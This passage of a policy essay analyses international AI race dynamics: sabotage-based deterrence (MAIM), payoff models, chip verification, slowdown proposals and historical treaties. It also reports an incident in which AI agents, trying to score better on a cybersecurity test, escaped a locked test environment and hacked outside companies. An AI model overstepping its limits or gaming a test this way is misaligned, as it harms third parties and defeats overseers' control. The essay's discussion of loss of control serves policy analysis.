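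Automation also arrives gradually. Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, and no single day in that period would have been an obvious time for China to intervene. The same might be true of a rise from 26 to 90 percent. Critics call this salami slicing, because a country can advance in many small steps, none of them large enough to provoke a response.

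Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Similarly, Delaney notes that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the risk still restrains it. A country could also learn from early, mild sabotage that it has gone too far.

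In these examples, the attacker knows that the act is hostile, as when one country shuts down another's power grid. But a company that improves its coding assistant may not realise that a foreign government regards this as the last step before an intelligence explosion. A vague red line would probably make companies and governments more cautious, but somebody could also cross it by accident.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Other countries could see violations more easily and would have more time to respond. This would mean giving up, or at least delaying, some of the benefits of advanced AI. Governments would be more likely to accept that as part of a negotiated limit than under threat.

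#### Stopping the project

A threat of sabotage deters only if it makes the project a bad investment. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that builds it and that trying costs 10. If sabotage would stop the project with probability s, the country can expect

100(1 − s) − 10

This is positive unless s is above 90 percent. With a 50 percent chance of failure, the saboteur would have to add a punishment worth more than 40. Abecassis's main worry is that MAIM begins as deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, but with such a large prize would probably turn into deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

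The record of sabotage doesn't suggest anything close to 90 percent. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In Jones's equation with λ = 0.6, losing 11 percent of research input would slow progress to 93 percent of its former pace. An AI developer whose training run fails can also restart from an earlier saved copy. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but carried on.

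Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more vulnerable than this. They argue that powerful countries could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that protecting a project properly would take money and time away from research. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it never stopped anyone, because a rival that kept fortifying its data centres and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and others could then decide what to do.

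A delay could matter a great deal when the race is close. If China were three months behind and sabotage delayed American developers by six months, China would take the lead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China. Two projects that keep damaging each other might reach superintelligence later, but their staff would spend much of the extra time on repairs and security.

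Sabotage might also cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. The Modern War Institute warns that corrupted data or false signals could damage the safeguards that keep an advanced AI under control. For this reason, it suggests that nuclear powers might agree not to sabotage some systems.

#### Keeping retaliation limited

MAIM also depends on the victim of sabotage not starting a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country might be too frightened of retaliation to carry out its threat. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and American leaders might assume that China's threat of sabotage was a bluff.

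The victim would also probably feel wronged, because training an AI model is ordinary business today and firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as governments understand the stakes, and compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that a country pursuing total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotaging its project is self-defence. That argument might persuade people if a government had announced such a goal, but it would be much less convincing if the target were a company that said it was building a better product.

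Covert action seems safer because the victim may not know whom to blame, but the victim could also retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage can stop a project whether or not anyone identifies the culprit. However, in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

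Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised the related danger of an attack based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. They are right that the motive for sabotage exists even without MAIM, but MAIM would also make sabotage more acceptable, which could lead to more mistaken attacks unless inspections also improved.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would take action that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. This result is very sensitive to his guesses, since 80 percent for each step would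 give 51 percent and 50 percent would give 13. Other countries could also behave differently from China. Russia, for example, may have more reason to sabotage a leader because it has less hope of catching up.

### The Manhattan trap

The same fear of attack is part of an argument against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions behind calls for an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments act rationally to protect themselves and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

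The first danger is war, because rivals that understood the stakes would regard an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. If they did not understand superintelligence, there would be no race. Hiding the project would be difficult because it would need so many computers and so much power. And if rivals thought they could win, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, since the United States gains little by funding research that rivals can steal, but preventing the theft gives them more reason to attack.

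The second danger is losing control of the AI, which would be especially harmful if it could defeat every army in the world. The AI would also have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead of its rivals, leaving little time to make it safe.

The third danger arises even if the United States wins the race and keeps control of the system. Whoever ran it, whether a company, an official or part of the military, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its enemies. They could use that advantage to stage a coup, even though the race was meant to protect democracy.

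Katzke and Futerman give an example of how racing can still look sensible. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. But the example leaves out the danger that building could provoke a war. If building also carried a separate 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer.

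They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. With the values they use, a country's payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Holding back is better if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will too, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

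The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the value of 2 for racing alone, which they set low because of the three dangers. A government that expected to keep control and thought its rivals would not dare to attack might set it at 12, which would make racing the better choice whatever the rival did. Their argument works best against people who believe in a decisive advantage but think a rival would not try to stop them from gaining it.

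Combined with Fearon's, it creates a problem for advocates of racing. Trying to build superintelligence first invites an attack if it could cancel nuclear deterrence, and being first is worth much less if it couldn't. Racing looks best when superintelligence is decisive and the rival doesn't realise this until too late, but a government cannot easily count on the rival's ignorance while publicly warning that the winner will rule the world.

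### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps bases her case for racing on the danger of a long, uncertain period before AGI. She draws on the security dilemma, a concept from the political scientist Robert Jervis. A country that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbours, who cannot tell whether its weapons are for defence. They arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Kreps cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

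Kreps also thinks AGI could help keep the peace. Governments could use it to predict how a blockade or sanctions might escalate and how an opponent would interpret their actions. If rivals used similar simulations, their expectations might converge even while their aims differed. Governments would need to reveal only enough about test results and computing power for others to follow their progress. Kreps doesn't expect them to share one system or open all their research.

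Whether speed reduces the total risk of war depends on how much it raises the risk each year. Suppose that each uncertain year carries a 2 percent risk of war. The total risk is 33 percent over twenty years and 10 percent over five. But if shortening the period to five years means rushing, and rushing raises the yearly risk to 8 percent, the total is 34 percent, about the same as over the twenty slower years. Brundage, who already sees companies cutting corners, expects rushing to add a great deal of risk.

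The early Cold War is better evidence for openness than for speed. American fears of a "missile gap" faded in 1961, after satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many had supposed. Building missiles faster would not have revealed that. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes much sooner, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so shortening it further will help less.

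### Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

The analogy with the Cold War is most useful for understanding fear. In both cases, a country may attack because it expects to become defenceless, and rivals have a common interest in avoiding a disaster that would hurt them all. Cold War strategists studied how crises escalate and how enemies can communicate during them, and no other body of work covers these problems as well.

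The technologies themselves have less in common:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What deterrence has to prevent | The use of weapons that both sides have | The creation of a system that nobody has |
| Result of carrying out the threat | Almost certain devastation | An uncertain delay |
| Proof that a rival has succeeded | A test explosion | Possibly none |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
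| Danger without a human decision | Low, because the weapons are inert | Possibly high, because the system can act |
| Difficulty of copying | High, because a bomb needs rare materials | Low for a thief who also has enough chips |

The second row matters most for MAIM. Nuclear deterrence can work despite a good deal of misunderstanding because retaliation would be so terrible that even a small chance of it deters. A rival could much more readily risk sabotage that might delay it by a few months.

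The nuclear analogy may also exaggerate how suddenly AI would change the balance of power. The atomic bomb's power was obvious immediately after Hiroshima, while electricity and the internet took decades to spread through economies and armies. If AI spreads as slowly, a country that falls behind would have time to adapt and less reason to attack. The Lowy Institute has published the opposing argument that a decisive prize for the first country to build AGI would make deterrence useless. Both arguments could be right about different kinds of progress, since rivals would have much more time to respond to a gradual spread through the economy than to an intelligence explosion.

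Nuclear deterrence took years to become stable. The first American submarine armed with ballistic missiles went on patrol in 1960, fifteen years after Hiroshima. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as mutual assured destruction has. They hope it can hold off a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until governments can check one another's AI projects without relying mainly on spies and threats.

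## Agreements and rules to slow or prevent it

Governments would need an agreement before they could inspect one another's AI projects. They would have to decide who must join, what to limit, how to detect a breach and what to do to a country that commits one.

### Worth more than nuclear limits, but harder to enforce

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that states had more to gain from limiting AI than from limiting nuclear weapons. Other countries can tolerate one more nuclear power, because deterrence has been stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. An AI able to start an intelligence explosion would endanger every country as soon as somebody built it, because it could cause an accident or make its owner dominant.

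They also expected AI limits to be harder to negotiate and enforce. Each advance in AI brings benefits now, while the danger is distant and unfamiliar. A nuclear bomb needs rare radioactive material and large special equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would therefore have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member country. Punishment for cheating might also come too late.

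Early detection therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that cheating is worth G to a country if it succeeds, and that the others have a probability d of catching it in time to impose a penalty P. Keeping the agreement is better when

d·P > (1 − d)·G

The penalty has to exceed a ninth of the prize if d is 90 percent, the whole prize if d is 50 percent, and nine times the prize if d is 10 percent. No trade sanction is that large if the prize is world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour agreements, admit in *Against racing to AGI* that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions.

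### What chips and data centres can reveal

Verification looks easier now than it did in 2011, because the leading models need enormous data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so governments could count them at the factory and track where they go.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on this by proposing a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At a realistic speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not quickly train a forbidden model.

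Better algorithms would erode this limit. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, after three years a legal training run could achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. The proposal therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, though inspectors would find this harder to check than the number of chips.

Knowing the chips' location doesn't reveal what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has had no serious testing. Developers will resist any check that could leak their designs, so the devices would have to prove that a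 company obeyed the rules without revealing how its models work.

A software explosion would be especially hard to police this way, because it needs no new chips. A data centre full of automated researchers runs the same kind of workload as one serving customers, so inspectors would need to know what the models were working on.

### Bargains between a leader and a laggard

A country that is behind may want something in return for giving up the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops its own research.

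In the model, two countries build up ordinary AI knowledge until one reaches a breakthrough at an unknown point. Each discovery benefits a country immediately, and benefits it more if the rival doesn't have it. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both countries. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, they race from then on. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and both face fewer accidents because there are fewer experiments.

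A bigger lead makes a bargain easier when ordinary AI is not very valuable, because a hopeless laggard has little to give up. When ordinary AI is more valuable, even a distant laggard keeps doing research, and a leader far ahead sees no reason to share its gains in exchange for the laggard stopping. A deal then requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their main example, only a gap of two discoveries works. The laggard prefers to try to overtake if the gap is one, and the leader prefers to keep everything for itself if it is three or more.

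Lower stakes can prevent a deal. If losing the race is a quarter as bad as in that example, the laggard would accept a bargain whatever the gap between them, but the leader would always refuse because it has less to fear from racing.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop its research. Payment works in some cases where sharing technology fails, but the gap grows while the laggard does no research, until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and never agrees. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. A sharing agreement can hold even without inspections if the breakthrough is far enough away that secret research isn't worth the expense and risk.

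The model's bargain ends the race, but it may not prevent a singularity, because the leader still builds the breakthrough technology. China, as the laggard, would have to accept that in advance, along with the consequences of losing. Nobody can convert a real lead into the model's units, but a three-month lead looks more like one at which the laggard would rather try to win. Chinese companies also have less reason to give anything up for access to American models if they can already learn a great deal from them through distillation.

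### The case for cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that even a country that expects to win should prefer cooperation. They start from the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assign, and revise them in three steps:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
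| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Their most original argument is that a race weakens safety research. Much of that research consists of tests for whether a system is dangerous, and those tests achieve little if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

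Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept the argument for racing that better AI will speed up safety research too, but several of the dangers they list are not technical. Better AI doesn't quickly produce a treaty that keeps the loser of a race from starting a war, or laws that keep dangerous people away from powerful systems.

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the extra value of cooperation, added in the final row, turns the game into a trust dilemma. If that row's numbers are taken literally, holding back is worthwhile for a country that thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one-third. The argument is therefore persuasive only if cooperation brings real benefits, such as inspections that work or shared safety research. The paper leaves open what a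 country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but considers such certainty unrealistic.

### A convention at the threshold

Governments may be unwilling to give up anything until the danger is obvious. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a plan that allows for this in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in January 2026. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic benchmarks, would declare when an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would promise in advance to respond to that declaration by pausing frontier development for one month and hosting a convention. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates.

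They would draft treaties on further AI development and on problems that an explosion might create, including new weapons, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States to remain in charge, much as it largely wrote the United Nations Charter.

The timing is the best part of the idea. A declared threshold turns a gradual process into an event that politicians can respond to. If the panel chose the moment well, the evidence would be clear, AI could help the negotiators, and other countries would still be strong enough for their threats to matter.

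It would also be very hard to choose well, since even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the acceleration there. A commenter on the proposal worried that the panel might declare an explosion that wasn't happening, or that everyone might wait for one while neglecting more gradual dangers. One month is also very short. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty by the end of 1966, but the rest of the world took until June 1968 to settle the final text.

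MacAskill concedes that the plan fails if an intelligence explosion takes only days or weeks, or if the leader is barely ahead. A three-month American lead would survive a one-month pause, but only narrowly. He describes the proposal as a work in progress and doesn't currently plan to develop it further.

### What current proposals would limit

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For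 Being Able to Pace*.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, trying to score better on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The breach led OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

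Dario Amodei cited the same incident when he called for a slowdown in September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law but rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law would require companies to assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, meet safety thresholds before going further, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help build its successor. It would also require outside tests, let the government block unsafe models, and place independent evaluators inside companies.

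Members of Congress have proposed their own rules. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would also create a power to suspend development, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) also covers the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026.

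| Proposal | What it would limit | When the limit would apply |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | If a slowdown became necessary |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to build the next | After every such model |
| FRONTIER Act | A company's AI development | When the government finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Until the government approves each one |
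| SAFE AI Act | The growth of capabilities, among other things | When the government requires it |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Always |
| Chan and colleagues' policy list | Scaling up automated AI research | Until safety measures are adequate, for example |

A rule's trigger matters as much as the limits it sets. To use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, officials would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and in a fast intelligence explosion the warning might come too late. A waiting period applies automatically, without proof of danger. The proposed ban needs no trigger, but its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human cognitive performance, which most researchers would call AGI. Companies and regulators could argue for years about whether a particular model met that definition.

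#### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's waiting period sets a minimum for the generation time, the quantity that matters most in Ord's mathematics. If each new model must wait 60 days before it helps build the next, at most about six generations fit into a year, however fast everything else becomes. A 90-day wait allows at most four. By Ord's result, growth could then never become infinite at a finite date.

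Growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation doubled the efficiency of AI, four generations in a year would multiply it by 16, and six would multiply it by 64. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. That allows up to 26 generations a year, which would multiply efficiency by about 67 million on the same assumption. The wait hardly constrains anything at present, because a training run can take three months.

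A waiting period would also have to treat each substantial update as a new model, because developers can keep improving a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. That would cover large jumps as well as frequent ones, but regulators would need a trustworthy measure of capability.

They put visibility first for this reason. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms improve, and some might have to accept resident auditors, as American nuclear plants do. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare ways to verify an agreement before anyone signs it, and to be able to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

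### Too self-serving or too weak

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wants to align AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep others out. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Chan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger, that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

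The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory tests cost a large company relatively little and could discourage a new competitor, although the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A waiting period, by contrast, hurts the leader most, because a rival three months behind could nearly catch up while the leader's best model was held back for 90 days.

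Anthropic has also slowed down without a law requiring it to, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls that "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows restraint, but it is small enough for the company to reverse at any time. Companies can't easily agree on a longer delay among themselves. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

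Others think he asks for far too little. In September, Representative Ro Khanna demanded a halt to self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). AI safety experts told Common Dreams that the November plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. That criticism is fair if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. The plan would slow its development, and Amodei believes developers can use the time to make it safe.

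President Trump rejected both positions. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them.

### Model releases and talks with China

Trump's own administration has nevertheless shown that a state can hold back an AI model. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events, and its title implies that the system is no longer really voluntary.

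So a government was able to stop a release within days, using a law written for other purposes and without waiting for Congress. But the delay lasted less than three weeks and affected only customers' access. An intelligence explosion would begin inside a company, with models that nobody outside could use. Stopping one would require control over internal research, so the proposals for resident evaluators matter more than any rule about releases.

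Relations with China have changed less. In September, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote. A hotline might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their main nuclear weapons until 1972.

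Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. That is close to the opposite of the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, in which the leader gets rivals to show restraint by sharing with them. Chip controls might still help if they convinced China that it couldn't win, but they could also lead China to believe that American talk of safety was meant to keep it behind.

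### Has prohibition worked before?

Vinge claimed that forbidding a technology only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The history of dangerous technologies gives some support to this claim, but doesn't support it as a general rule.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons is the best evidence against his view. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager credit much of this restraint to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The Americans and Soviets had not planned to offer that access, but other governments refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states without it.

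Some historians doubt that the exchange was so important, and American protection also persuaded many allies to do without a bomb. Sharing civilian technology could also help countries build weapons. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers then began to require countries to accept non-proliferation agreements before receiving help. Studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, while those that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. Still, North Korea joined the treaty, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

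The treaty restrained countries that were behind. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, so the treaty is weak evidence that the leader in a race would give up a technology it was about to master.

Biological weapons are much closer to what Vinge feared. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

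The United States kept the ban while the Soviet Union, its main rival, broke it for two decades, as Vinge would have predicted. But the cheating never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because the United States still had nuclear weapons. A country that kept a ban on superintelligence while its rival broke it might have no such protection.

Scientists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms until someone had assessed the risks. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions, and most of the work resumed. Nobody used the pause to gain a lasting lead, but it was short, and the biologists involved were few enough to know one another and had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

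These cases suggest that Vinge's claim holds best when cheating is easy to hide and the potential gain is large. AI chips and data centres are at least as hard to hide as uranium plants, but a better algorithm is easier to hide than a germ laboratory. An agreement that limited only hardware could therefore work for some years, but it would become harder to verify as better software let smaller clusters do the same work.
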